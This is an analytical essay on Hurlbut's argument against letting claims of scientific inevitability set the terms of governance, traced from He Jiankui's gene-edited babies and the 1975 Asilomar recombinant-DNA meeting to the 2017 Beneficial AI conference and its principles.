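# Hurlbut's "Problem of Progress": From Human Genome Editing to AI

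## Hurlbut's case against letting scientific progress set the terms of governance

Human genome editing is the deliberate alteration of DNA in human cells. It became much easier after 2012, when Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA where the researcher chooses. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of the rules in this field, dates the start of a new era of human gene transfer to their paper. Charpentier and Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

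Somatic editing alters cells that play no part in reproduction, such as blood or liver cells, so its effects end with the patient. Germline genome editing, also called heritable genome editing, alters eggs, sperm or embryos, and the resulting person can pass the change on to children who never agreed to it. Ethical opinion on the two also differs. *Long-read sequencing and next-generation CRISPR editors*, a medical review from July 2026, describes somatic therapy as generally permissible where the evidence of safety and benefit is strong, but calls for clear ethical boundaries and international agreement on germline editing. In *“What if” should precede “whether” and “how” in the social conversation*, Houtman, Geuverink and colleagues (2023) also worry that removing a condition from future children may express a low opinion of people who have it now.

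In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited at the embryo stage, and a long-running argument over who should control the technique became urgent. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, objected that much of this argument started from the assumption that heritable editing would arrive, which left the public to discuss only the conditions. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence are now having a similar argument, often in similar words.

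### The 2020 article

Hurlbut made the case in *Imperatives of Governance: Human Genome Editing and the Problem of Progress*, published in a special issue of *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine* in February 2020 (pp. 177–194). Hurlbut begins by agreeing with a resolution then before the US Senate that germline editing "touches on all of humanity", and so asks how "we as a human community" should govern it. This includes asking whether anyone should edit the germline, for what purposes, within what limits, and who should decide.

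A less obvious question concerns the agenda. The Center for Genetics and Society's *'Perspectives' on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a review of the issue by an advocacy group critical of heritable editing, quotes Hurlbut as examining both the authority of those who decide and "what questions should (and should not) be asked in the first place". Much of his argument depends on the second point. A committee that asks which safety tests an embryo-editing trial must pass has already assumed that there will be a trial, even if no member has argued for one.

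Hurlbut then looks at scientists' record of governing themselves and contends that He Jiankui followed the norms of his professional community. If so, self-governance is a weak safeguard. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they do it first and argue about it afterwards. Hurlbut recalls this remark at the end of the article and warns the public against ceding authority to "those who would mistake the sweetness of their own success for progress". A successful experiment shows that something can be done, but the people who ran it have no special claim to judge whether it makes human life better.

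Hurlbut's argument is most open to challenge where it moves from "this affects everyone" to "everyone should have a say". Drug approval and air traffic control also affect everyone, and most people are content to leave them to specialists. Hurlbut needs a further premise, that such delegation must come from the public and covers only the questions the public has chosen to hand over. His verb "cede" suggests that he accepts this premise. On this view, authority starts with citizens, and scientists who set the agenda unasked have taken authority that citizens did not give them.

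### Three false imperatives

In a talk to the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy with the same main title as the article, *Imperatives of Governance*, Hurlbut (2019) named three "false imperatives", assumptions mistaken for necessities.

Hurlbut objects to the idea of "science first, ethics second." His example is the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who said of where germline modification might lead, "I'm going to worry about that when I get there." Hurlbut replies that many societies had already worried about it and reached a view. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's bioethics convention permits an intervention on the human genome only if it does not aim to change the genome of any descendants. In 1980, the leaders of national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies wrote to the Carter administration about what genetic engineering meant for the dignity of the individual. *Should We Alter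 the Human Genome?*, a January 2020 opinion piece in Scientific American by Hurlbut and two co-authors, describes heritable editing as a line that people had for decades thought no one should cross.

Richard Hynes, who co-chaired a US National Academies committee on genome editing, read that history differently. He said in 2017 that people had drawn the line mostly because no one was able to do what it ruled out. On that reading, the norm lapses once the technique exists. Slides hosted by the National Academies include the same quotation under the heading "Obsolete Norms?" The question is fair, since a rule against something impossible is easy to adopt. But Article 13 does not state that reason, and nobody needs a treaty to forbid what cannot happen. A bigger difficulty for Hurlbut is that the convention binds only the states that ratified it, and neither China nor the United States is among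 them. The article proves that ethics came first in some places, which refutes the idea that it always comes second, but it falls well short of showing that the world had settled on a view.

Hurlbut also criticizes the lag narrative, in which science moves ahead and law, ethics and the public can only catch up. He quotes Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who said in 2017 that the speed of the science "outpaces society's ability to grasp its implications", and that this is always the case. Hurlbut objects that this narrative treats the direction of science as settled and lets society choose only how fast it catches up. In his view, citizens should settle what progress means and whether a line of research ought to go ahead at all, a choice he describes as one "for We the People". *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a December 2025 study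 of South Africa, still uses the narrative. It opens by asking what duties regulators have once a technology has run ahead of political agreement, and who should settle "when, and under what conditions", but not whether, heritable editing may reach the clinic.

The lag narrative still has some truth in it. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, published in June 2026, points out that a legal system may ban one class of interventions and then fail to classify the next generation of tools coherently. It proposes institutions that can revise their judgments as the technology changes. Hurlbut could accept nearly all of this, because a ban needs updating just as a licence does, and updating a rule is not the same as relaxing it.

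The last of the three holds that once a line has been crossed there is no going back. Hurlbut cites the organizers of the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, held in Hong Kong days after He's announcement. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they judged the risks too great to permit clinical trials yet, but thought it "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". A translational pathway is the series of steps by which a laboratory technique becomes a treatment. Two weeks later an editorial urged scientists to reach international agreement, and Michigan Public (2018) carried Hurlbut's response. He asked why one man's crossing of a line should make it urgent to agree on how to cross it next time, adding, "Isn't the right question whether it should be crossed?" His talk also cites Article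 28 of the same European convention, which requires governments to see that the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine receive public discussion, a duty that remains after one scientist's breach.

### What follows if a technology really is inevitable

An inevitability claim strengthens all three imperatives. This is the claim that a technology will be developed whatever anyone decides, so there is no reason to debate whether it should be. Hurlbut quotes a member of the international commission on clinical germline editing who had said in 2015 that it "is going to happen, and to think otherwise is naïve". The Center for Genetics and Society's *False Inevitabilities and Irrational Exuberance* had already criticized commentators for "touting the 'inevitability'" of human germline editing. There are several ways to object to such a claim, and they need different evidence.

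The claim that heritable editing is inevitable may be false. Countries do refuse or restrict technologies that work, and the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, whom Houtman and colleagues quote, finds that world political opinion on heritable editing leans toward a ban or at least a moratorium. But restrictions in many countries don't guarantee that nobody will go ahead, and in 2018 someone edited an embryo and brought a child to birth. So the claim is true if it means only that someone would do this. The prediction that heritable editing will become ordinary medicine is much larger, and one birth announcement does little to support it.

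Hurlbut's second complaint is that claims of inevitability help bring about what they predict. A researcher who believes that editing is coming anyway has good reason to prepare for it, a funder has good reason to pay for the preparation, and an opponent has less reason to keep opposing it. In a December 2018 interview, He Jiankui told Hurlbut that society would never reach a consensus by waiting, but that one safe, healthy child would speed up science, ethics and law together. "So, I break the glass," he said. He Jiankui used this belief to explain his actions, but we can't tell from the interview whether he would have stopped without it. He was under worldwide condemnation and had every motive to present himself as speeding up what was already coming.

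Hurlbut's main argument holds even if he loses both of those disputes, because a correct prediction doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. He spoke on this at Harvard in November 2020, in a talk titled *Can't Stop Progress: Inevitability as Authorization in the Politics of Genome Editing*. Tax evasion is inevitable, but no one concludes that evaders should write the tax code. Even if some clinic will offer edited embryos, a society still has to decide whether to fund the research, license the clinic, grant the patent, prosecute the doctor or call the result medicine.

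A true prediction does affect how much such decisions can achieve. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, argue that neither a moratorium nor national and international law is likely to work, and that the international community of stakeholders, researchers, clinicians and others directly involved should build an "informed adaptive consensus". They may well be right about enforcement, but the weakness of a law does not by itself justify the authority of those in the field.

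### From "CRISPR Democracy" to the observatory

Hurlbut had developed much of this case by 2015, when he, the Harvard scholar of science and technology Sheila Jasanoff and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha published *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology. The paper traced the "air of inevitability" around germline editing to things people approve of. Medicine has a duty to relieve suffering, so any discovery that might do so creates pressure to move it quickly from the laboratory into patients. Commerce adds to the pressure. Under US law, publicly funded discoveries are expected to reach the market, and a patent fight over CRISPR was already under way, with perhaps a billion dollars in royalties at stake. The three write that these arrangements are choices made by legislatures and courts, which have rarely reexamined them.

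The essay mainly criticizes the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. The organizers of the first genome editing summit had taken the conference as a precedent. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut object that experts in such meetings narrow the discussion to the risks they know best, then treat wider objections as a failure to understand the science. They say studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that opponents often understand the facts but disagree about how to live well with the technology. If that is right, better science education will not end the opposition.

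They also insist on the option of refusing a technology. Their example is a 2011 report by Germany's national Ethics Council on testing embryos for genetic disease before implantation. Eleven members wanted the procedure banned. The other thirteen would allow it under tight restrictions, and parliament followed them. The minority wrote that an enlightened relationship to technology includes "the decision not to use it if it violates fundamental norms or rights". Germany did not ban the procedure in the end, so the case is weaker evidence of refusal than it first looks. But it does show a legislature treating a ban as a real option for a procedure that worked and that other countries already used.

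In Jasanoff's field, a sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared and institutionally backed picture of the future that a technology will bring about. Such a picture makes some answers seem plausible and others unthinkable. Hurlbut's chapter on the legacy of Asilomar appeared in a 2015 volume on the subject that Jasanoff edited with Sang-Hyun Kim. A good example from *CRISPR Democracy* is the image of the genome as a book and CRISPR as the editor who corrects its typos. Anyone who accepts this image will find correction obviously desirable and ask only how accurate it is. But in the special issue that carried Hurlbut's article, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, Ethan Weiss described how his family first wished away his daughter's albinism and later came to cherish it. More data on editing accuracy would not resolve the disagreement between Weiss and someone who sees albinism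 as a typo to correct.

As a remedy, Hurlbut and Jasanoff proposed in *Nature* in 2018 a global observatory that would work on the questions gene editing raises and leave decisions to others. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes it as an international network of scholars and organizations, modelled on those for human rights and climate change. In his 2019 talk, Hurlbut said it would collect ethical and policy deliberations from around the world, analyse why societies treat the same technique differently, and convene people whom the usual meetings leave out, including religious communities and others who are neither scientists nor professional ethicists. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing now exists, with Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut as co-directors, but it has no power to permit or forbid anything. Hurlbut lists a grant of about $2 million for it from the John Templeton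 Foundation, for 2020 to 2023.

### Objections

Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argued nearly the opposite in the same special issue, in an essay called "Who's Afraid of the Big Bad (Germline Editing) Wolf?" The Center for Genetics and Society, in an unsympathetic account, says Charo reasons that earlier reproductive technologies did not have the catastrophic social effects people feared, and that a sperm bank promising donors of genius failed as a business. This is a serious point about forecasting, because if critics have predicted disaster at each step and been wrong, their next prediction deserves less trust.

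Hurlbut can answer that his argument is about who has the right to decide, not whether disaster follows, and that a good outcome does not confer that right after the fact. He can also question who judged the outcomes. *CRISPR Democracy* credits contraception and assisted reproduction with giving women new independence, but notes that they also changed the meaning of choices that had once been normal. Prenatal testing let parents avoid the birth of a seriously ill child, but left disability groups afraid that others would see their members as mistakes. An observer looking for apocalypse would miss these changes. Still, Charo's history challenges Hurlbut to explain what societies lost, because it suggests that they can absorb reproductive technologies without first agreeing on what progress means.

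The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans raise a different challenge. According to Ross's *Handservant of Technocracy* (2022), they and Martin Weinel hold that democracies are justified in deferring to specialists because of their knowledge, and cannot prosper without doing so. Falling trust in experts makes Collins and Evans more wary of public participation as a cure-all. Darrin Durant adds that experts can be wrong or corrupt and still have a claim to a privileged role where their knowledge is relevant.

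Much of this is compatible with Hurlbut, who does not propose putting technical questions, such as how often CRISPR cuts DNA in the wrong place, to a vote. The disagreement is over who decides which questions are technical. Jasanoff, in Ross's summary, would limit expert authority to a narrow area that the public has delegated. Collins and Evans could reply that a public without technical knowledge will draw that boundary badly, and Hurlbut has no full answer to them. He and his 2015 co-authors offer a procedure, taken from a 1996 report of the US National Research Council, in which citizens and experts repeatedly return to how they first framed a problem and revise it in the light of experience. This makes a bad boundary easier to correct but does not prevent one.

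The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh disputes that there is any democratic gap to fill. According to a summary by BioEdge, she argues that psychological biases toward the status quo and toward bad news would make a broad consensus on heritable editing close to impossible, and that it is better to rely on expert opinion and government regulation, which are "already subject to democratic controls". Hurlbut could reply that if legislation counts as the public's voice, then so do the statutes and treaties that forbid heritable editing, and the people who call those rules obsolete are overriding it.

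The most awkward challenge comes from Christian Ross, then at Tufts University, who shares most of Hurlbut's worries. Ross followed what experts said about public engagement from the 2015 summit onward. The organizers of that summit declared the decision "not one for scientists to make alone" and made broad societal consensus a condition of going ahead. Ross finds that they treated consensus as another obstacle to clinical use, like safety. By the 2018 summit they were planning how to reach clinical use. A speaker there praised as successes some engagement exercises in which lay participants were told to "stick to the empirical" and leave value judgments aside. A 2020 report by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society called public engagement as important as the clinical steps, but said that how to conduct it was beyond the committee's charge. Ross concludes that this kind of engagement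 strengthens expert control, because scientists gain a reputation for responsibility without giving up any of their power over the agenda.

Ross's evidence comes from experts' speeches and reports, so it shows how they pictured public engagement but not whether any actual exercise changed a decision. The finding is persuasive within that limit, and Hurlbut had anticipated much of it. *CRISPR Democracy* had already criticized one-time consultations that follow terms the organizers fix beforehand and leave out poor and marginalized people. He would reply to Ross that the public should be involved earlier, when the questions are being written.

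A Dutch national dialogue described by Houtman and colleagues gives some idea of what that looks like. It opened with three animated films of life in 2039, one set in a Netherlands that had rejected embryo modification. Moderators told participants that none of these futures was inevitable, and people could consider what they wanted before anyone asked them whether or how to proceed. Even so, a small team chose the three futures. The observatory has the same problem, since its directors, who are professors, choose whom to convene. Houtman and colleagues add that engagement commissioned by governments generally feeds into policy, while the results of engagement started by researchers do not reliably reach policymakers.

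## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and the claim that he followed his colleagues' norms

He Jiankui was a researcher and biotechnology entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and one couple dropped out. His team fertilized the eggs in the laboratory and injected CRISPR along with the sperm to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. ASU News' *Shocking announcement of world’s 1st gene-edited babies ushers in brave new world* (2018) gives the figures he later presented: 31 embryos injected, about 70 percent of them edited, and two implanted in the woman who gave birth to twin girls, Lulu and Nana.

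The edit was meant to protect the girls from catching HIV later in life, not to treat an illness. Washing the sperm before fertilization already keeps a father's HIV from his child, and the team did wash it, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all*. Neither girl has the 32-letter deletion He Jiankui intended, and the procedure also changed their DNA in other places.

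On 25 November 2018, just before the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing in Hong Kong, MIT Technology Review reported He Jiankui's project and he posted a series of YouTube videos about it. Three days later he defended the work at the summit and, under questioning, disclosed a second pregnancy, which led to a third child. David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the organizing committee, called the experiment irresponsible and "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In China, the *People's Daily* at first celebrated the work as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the item as condemnation spread.

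Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethics papers and that other people had taken blood tests in place of the couples, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. According to Chen and colleagues, China then had no explicit and binding rule on editing the human genome, only ministry guidelines from 2003 that ruled out implanting a modified embryo but lacked legal force.

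### Was he a rogue?

In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, a 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Stanford law professor Henry Greely wrote that He Jiankui had secretly done something he knew, or should have known, most people would condemn. Greely wanted journals and funders to shun him for a long time so that no ambitious scientist would follow his example.

Hurlbut also condemned the experiment, telling the summit that "categorically this should not have been done". But he denied that it departed from how science usually works. He compared it to the birth of the first test-tube baby in 1978. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed IVF, had also gone ahead without thorough preclinical research and told the popular press before their peers could review the work. Edwards later won a Nobel Prize. A young scientist who studied that history could reasonably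 conclude that other scientists would forgive the first person to carry out such a procedure, as long as the baby was healthy.

Part of Hurlbut's evidence is the interview of 26 December 2018 in which He Jiankui dismissed waiting for consensus. He Jiankui also recalled a famous scientist's advice: "Don’t worry about the ethics, in five years, ten years, everything will change." The slides for Hurlbut's 2019 talk, *Imperatives of Governance*, don't name the scientist, so nobody else can check the story, and He Jiankui had a motive to share the blame.

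Other evidence doesn't depend on his memory. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?* notes that organizers had invited him to speak at several gene-editing meetings, some of them about whether germline modification was acceptable. He had told many of his scientific peers what he intended, and the Chinese government had chosen him for its leading talent programme. He also seems to have expected praise. *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2018) reports that few people looked more surprised by the outrage than he did.

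He Jiankui even told the summit that he had followed the guidelines that a US National Academies committee issued in 2017. *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) summarizes those guidelines as a rule to proceed with extreme caution if society agrees. Society had not agreed, so he had not followed them. He also broke older rules. His consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research and did not discuss what might happen if CRISPR cut the wrong piece of DNA, and he hid his stakes in genetic testing companies from the couples. He also forged an ethics approval, which is misconduct in any laboratory, and the ambitions he shared with his colleagues do not excuse it.

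So Greely is right about the written rules on consent, review and risk, which He Jiankui broke. Hurlbut's claim is better supported for the unwritten expectations, such as being first and dealing with the ethics later. I would not say "he followed the norms of his community" without specifying which norms.

A better consent form would not have settled whether embryo editing is a decent response to stigma. In his slides, Hurlbut quotes a participant who said the couples knew that a preventive drug could give them a healthy child. That weakens the charge that nobody understood the alternatives, at least for this family. The couples joined anyway because the drug "cannot cure prejudice", and the participant said society had coerced them. Hurlbut called the experiment a genetic fix for a social problem.

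Greely's essay also names at least seven people who had talked with He Jiankui about editing human embryos, including Hurlbut himself and his father William, a bioethicist at Stanford. Each said he had discouraged the idea. Several suspected that He Jiankui might go ahead anyway, and a few knew of the pregnancies, though Greely does not say who belonged to which group. None told anyone in advance. Greely thinks they should have, but concedes it was unclear whom to tell.

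Hurlbut says he discussed the ethics of CRISPR with He Jiankui, advised against the experiment, and saw in him motives that are widespread in science. By 2020 he had also written that numerous prominent scientists encouraged the work. That is hard to reconcile with a list of people who all say they discouraged it, and after a scandal both sides have reasons to remember selectively. Nobody disputes that people who knew about the work kept silent. This supports Hurlbut's view that the community was poor at policing itself, though he kept silent too.

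### How "whether" became "how"

The summit organizers issued their call for a "translational pathway" the day after He Jiankui spoke. Françoise Baylis, who helped organize the 2015 summit, writes in Angrist, Barrangou and colleagues (2020), *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, that the 2018 organizers still asked for public dialogue but dropped the earlier condition of broad societal consensus. George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School and one of the organizers, told the summit it was time to move on from whether germline editing was ethically permissible and outline a route to the clinic. Greely, who sees a strong case for germline editing in a few applications, thought the organizers' statement could easily give the impression that the public might comment but scientists would decide.

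Two weeks later, the presidents of two US academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an editorial, "Wake-up call from Hong Kong". Michigan Public quotes them as wanting to maintain the public's trust that genome editing would someday treat or prevent disease. In 2019 the US academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission. Its original task was to develop a framework for germline editing "should society conclude such applications are acceptable". *Genome-Edited Babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, points out that the final wording of the task replaced "society" with "a country".

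Either wording formally leaves the decision open. But the academies set up a commission, held meetings and published a report on the second half of the sentence, and did nothing comparable for the first. Hurlbut and his co-authors objected in Scientific American that this "prejudges the issue", because a small, self-appointed committee would set the conditions for work that humanity had not yet agreed to. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha questioned how the agenda for global governance framed the problem and whom it represented. They wanted scientists to examine their own practices continuously, together with other scholars and members of the public from varied political and religious backgrounds.

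The commission, with 18 members from 10 nations, reported in September 2020. The National Academy of Medicine's *New Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing Released* (2020) gives the main finding that no existing technology could make precise changes reliably enough for clinical use. The commission would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with almost no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. He Jiankui's CCR5 edit would have failed these standards on several grounds.

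Hurlbut called the commission's work "more opiate than solution". He wrote that the commission had worked out how to do responsibly what He Jiankui did irresponsibly, and that both assumed heritable editing is inevitable and that someone else will write the rules if we do not. The comparison is harsh, since the commission's rules would have stopped He Jiankui's experiment. Eric Lander, a member of the commission, said its conclusions amounted to an extended moratorium.

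Eric Meslin, president of the Council of Canadian Academies, liked the report, but his reading supports Hurlbut's narrower charge. He too saw that it focused on the criteria for heritable editing and no longer on whether to deploy it, which he called "a sensible pragmatic turn". The sociologist John Evans compared the pathway to an expensive bridge to a remote island, built with society's money by people who then say that society need not use it.

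Drawing up the plans before deciding whether to allow heritable editing has some merit. The commission worked out how few couples could benefit, and Baylis, a critic of heritable editing, commended it for that. Anyone deciding whether to allow the technique needs to know this number. But a body asked only for a pathway has no occasion to conclude that the number is too small to justify one.

### Bans, start-ups and inevitability

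*Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering*, a 2023 New Atlantis editorial, argues that democracies have already decided against heritable genome editing. By 2020, seventy countries, including the United States, had laws restricting or prohibiting it. The editors call this a political consensus and warn that further debate will tend to loosen the existing rules. Their warning applies to Hurlbut too, since he keeps asking for more deliberation.

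The American ban is a rider that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills since 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving heritably modified embryos, but privately funded laboratory research remains legal. In 2019 lobbyists nearly got the rider removed, but the House Appropriations Committee restored it almost unanimously. Hurlbut told Undark, for *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), that the rider had "held a line" and given people time to discuss whether the pause should become permanent. He therefore treats the ban as provisional, while the New Atlantis editors treat it as a settled judgment against the practice.

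The editors are right that a statute is a decision, and that people who want to change it should have to make their case. But "consensus" is too strong a word. A 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries found that majorities in every country favoured editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth, yet majorities in 16 of them considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology. South Africa's health research ethics council opened a regulated path towards heritable editing in May 2024, after consulting little beyond research ethics committees, and repealed it in July 2025 under criticism. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* defends the substance of the guidelines but attributes their repeal to the narrow consultation.

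In 2019 Lander, Feng Zhang, Charpentier and others called for a moratorium in *Nature*. Greely thought such calls were partly political theatre, because most countries where the work could easily be done already prohibited it. The organizers of the third summit, in London in 2023, found that the safety evidence and the public debate were both still incomplete. In May 2025 the leaders of three gene-therapy organizations estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research.

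Several companies are less willing to wait. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, announced what NPR (2025) described as the first company with public plans for gene-edited babies. That company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells by September. A rival, Preventive, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio advertises genes for height and intelligence.

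In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported base editing in human embryos. This technique rewrites single DNA letters without cutting both strands. Brown (2026), in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, notes that it avoided the chromosomal damage of earlier methods. Another problem is mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. A clinic can safely test only a few cells, so it may implant an embryo without knowing what the rest contain.

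The headline of Kleeman's 2026 Guardian profile of Tie includes the quotation "There is no way to stop this." Events since 2018 offer some evidence about whether that is true. He Jiankui expected a healthy first child to speed everything up, and within days scientific leaders began planning a route to the clinic. But China tightened its law, and serious violations there now carry up to seven years in prison. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years in the field, told Undark that he saw no sign of anyone pushing towards the clinic until 2025.

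The companies' efforts to change or avoid bans also suggest that bans matter. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the US rider. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. But one permissive country would be enough for another birth, and Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with good funding this could probably happen abroad within 12 to 24 months.

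Whether germline editing would then become ordinary medicine depends on who wants it. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples certain to pass one on to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can have their embryos screened instead. Berry drew a commercial conclusion, writing on a slide that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". Hurlbut expects many parents to use it reluctantly, because others have or to spare a child discrimination. If he is right, widespread use could look like free choice even though few of the parents had wanted the technology to exist.

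He Jiankui was released from prison in 2022 and has opened a new laboratory in Beijing. He told Connolly of The Spectator that he will not implant another edited embryo until society accepts the practice. He had earlier told Hurlbut that society never would.

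## The Asilomar meetings, from recombinant DNA in 1975 to AI in 2017

David Baltimore, who in 2018 called He Jiankui's experiment a failure of self-regulation, had helped create the best-known example of scientists regulating themselves. In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA spliced from different sources is called recombinant DNA. The monkey virus could cause cancer, and Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory.

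Other biologists raised similar worries at a conference in 1973, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg. Baltimore, a member, later recalled that most of them "didn't want to see" certain experiments done at all. In 1974 the group published a letter in three leading journals asking researchers to halt such work voluntarily until someone had assessed the risks. Some biologists disagreed with the moratorium, but they kept to it.

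In February 1975 Berg's group convened a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how work could resume. Between 140 and 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists. Four non-scientists took part, according to a participant's account in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). The writer was one of the four, and had to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped and hurt someone. A dozen journalists also attended.

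The participants sorted experiments by risk and set a level of containment for each level of risk. There were four levels of physical containment, meaning barriers around the laboratory, and three of biological containment, meaning organisms unlikely to survive outside it. These rules replaced the general freeze, though some experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned them into official guidelines for the scientists it funded, but these did not apply to privately funded laboratories.

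### What the scientists left off the agenda

*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut, lists what the 1975 meeting left out. The organizers explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics. Participants hardly touched on ecology, and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess those risks reliably. Patents, farmers and food supply did not come up, and no participants came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

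The three authors trace the later fights over genetically modified crops to these omissions. Those fights included wrecked field trials, boycotts and a World Trade Organization case. The disputes closely match the omissions, but the same fights might have happened even if the meeting had spent a day on crops, because a meeting in California could not have settled what European shoppers wanted to eat.

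Hurlbut also wrote two papers of his own on Asilomar that year, "Limits of Responsibility" and the book chapter "Remembering the Future". Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, summarize the first as an argument that a democracy should shape technologies by a collective view of the public good rather than leave this to the people who stand to profit. By settling which dangers counted, the scientists at Asilomar also gained a say over when the public had anything to respond to. If the only danger is an escaped microbe and the experts report that they have contained it, the public has nothing left to debate. Taylor and Dewsbury, whom Blue and Hogan quote, describe a public that waits for science to judge "when a democratic reaction is warranted".

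Local officials and residents also helped regulate recombinant DNA research. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, calls the biologists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do this research in the city. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, with scientists explaining their experiments to nonspecialists, under threat of a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. The city passed an ordinance in February 1977, after residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other towns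 also debated the research.

Hurlbut's criticism therefore fits the conference better than the whole history of recombinant DNA. The Cambridge episode even supports his argument, because people without technical training improved on the experts' rules without driving the research away, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. But most of the bargaining there was about safety, so it is a better example of the public helping to decide how research is done than of the public debating what counts as progress.

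### The 2017 conference and its principles

Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to AI. They cite Hurlbut's two 2015 papers and his later work with Jasanoff and Saha, but not the 2020 article, so they take up his case against Asilomar without his fuller argument about progress.

Blue and Hogan criticise the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. In January 2017 it held a conference called Beneficial AI at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Blue and Hogan see a repeat of the 1970s pattern of invited experts, guiding principles and a call for a moratorium, though this time the call for a moratorium came last.

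They give the 2017 attendance as over 1,000. The institute's page (Conn 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*) lists 157 people, including those missing from the group photograph, which is about as many as attended in 1975. The larger figure may come from the number of people who signed the principles afterwards, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* put at more than 1,500 within weeks.

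Blue and Hogan charge first that the conference set an agenda for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They point to speakers such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to the sessions on superintelligence, and to principles that treat advanced AI as coming and desirable. In their view, this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power.

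The programme supports part of this. Two of the five main sessions dealt with human-level AI and superintelligence. But another dealt with jobs and income and another with law and ethics, and only five of the 23 principles are listed under "Longer-term Issues". Others cover privacy, liberty, the sharing of prosperity and the use of AI by courts. Blue and Hogan also describe the sessions as partly about ways to circumvent regulation, but the description they quote is about how to update laws and treaties "to keep pace with AI". That is a good example of Hurlbut's lag narrative, although it is not evasion. The organizers asked whether human-level AI would happen as a matter of forecasting, and no session title was about whether anyone should build it.

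The criticism of the 1975 meeting only partly fits the 2017 one. Berg's colleagues kept ethics off the agenda in 1975, while the institute gave it a session and a section of the principles in 2017. But adding topics did not change who chose them, and Blue and Hogan's second criticism was that the public had no part in shaping the agenda.

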